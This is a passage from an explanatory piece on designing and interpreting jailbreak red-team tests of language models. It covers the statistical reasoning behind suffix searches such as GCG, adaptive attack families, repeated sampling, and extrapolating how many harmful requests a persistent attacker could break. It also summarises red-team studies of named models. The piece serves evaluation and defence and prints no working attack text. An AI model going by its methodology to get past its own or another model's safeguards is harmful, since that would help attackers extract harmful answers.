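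m = √(120 × (1 − ρ)/ρ) = √(120 × 0.7/0.3) ≈ 17

requests per suffix. In 100 hours, the developer could then test about 263 suffixes, worth 770 independent trials. With 100 requests per suffix, the same time would cover 164 suffixes, worth 533.

### Spending on variety, and starting again after a fix

Searches of the same kind may all miss the same weakness. Suppose a model is vulnerable to one of ten families of attack, and each search within that family succeeds half the time. A developer who picks one family at random and runs 30 searches in it has about a 10% chance of finding the weakness. Running three searches in each of the ten families raises the chance to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A developer should therefore try new families of attack before testing its existing suffixes on more prompts.

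*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful goals with four families of automated attack, and checked each apparent success by a majority vote of three judge models. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. A test that used only the fixed disguises would have missed most of the weaknesses, even with many thousands of requests.

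Red-teamers should keep some requests out of the search, so that they can measure the success rate on new ones. Akar's suffix for Gemma-2-2B worked less often on new requests than on those used to find it. Bounty programmes usually give participants the target questions in advance, which makes the attackers' work easier but leaves it uncertain how well their methods work on other questions. Even if the eight questions in Anthropic's tests were a random sample that the attackers had never seen, success on all eight would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method works on at least 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 69% of such questions.

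Developers should also report the success rate of the most effective suffix, as well as the average. In the example where a tenth of suffixes work on half of all requests, the average is 6.8%, but an attacker needs only one suffix and will choose a strong one. The highest of 100 measured rates is partly luck, so developers should retest the top few suffixes on fresh requests to avoid exaggerating the worst case.

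After a fix, the search has to start again, because a model that resists the old suffixes may still be vulnerable to new ones. Retrained image classifiers had the same problem with new perturbations. Earlier failed searches don't count toward the new total, because they attacked a different model. If the developer wants to keep the upper bound near 10%, each substantial change to the model requires another 30 searches. Companies that guard a model with classifiers can fix the classifiers without retraining the model, which is quicker, but they need just as many new searches.

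### Failures specific to one request

Testing many suffixes on a few prompts can miss failures that affect only particular requests. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, although they refused others in the same category. The two task-specific jailbreaks of Fable 5 are also narrow failures.

If a model wrongly answers 0.5% of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and it takes 598 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Trying more suffixes on the same 100 requests wouldn't help. A sensible budget therefore covers both many suffix searches with a modest number of prompts each and a single pass over a much larger set of requests with no suffix.

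A request that the model refuses once may still succeed on a later attempt, because models choose their words partly at random. If p is the chance that a given request succeeds on one attempt, then after N independent attempts the share of requests broken at least once is

the average over requests of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Averaging p across requests first overestimates how many will break. Suppose half the requests have p = 10% and half have p = 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each request, nearly all of the first half and about 10% of the second will have broken, or 55% overall. Using the average p of about 5% for every request would predict 99%. After 10,000 attempts on each, practically every request will have broken. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many attempts each request received.

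Researchers disagree about how to extrapolate from small numbers of attempts to large ones. Earlier work fitted a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that this factor changes gradually as attempts increase. Biroli's model assumes that requests vary in difficulty and that the difficulties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The model was fitted to at most 100 variations of each request and predicted the results for 10,000 variations. Its predictions also held for requests left out of the fit.

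In this model, the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. A developer who fits a power law to a small test could therefore underestimate how many requests a persistent attacker would break. Biroli tested only open models with three to nine billion parameters. The theory covers independent attempts, not GCG or other searches that learn from each failure, so a developer can't use it to predict how many suffix searches to run.

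A developer can also save computation by varying the number of attempts per request. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. For jailbreak tests, this would mean making few attempts on requests the model complies with at once and many on those it has always refused, where a low true compliance rate is hardest to distinguish from zero.
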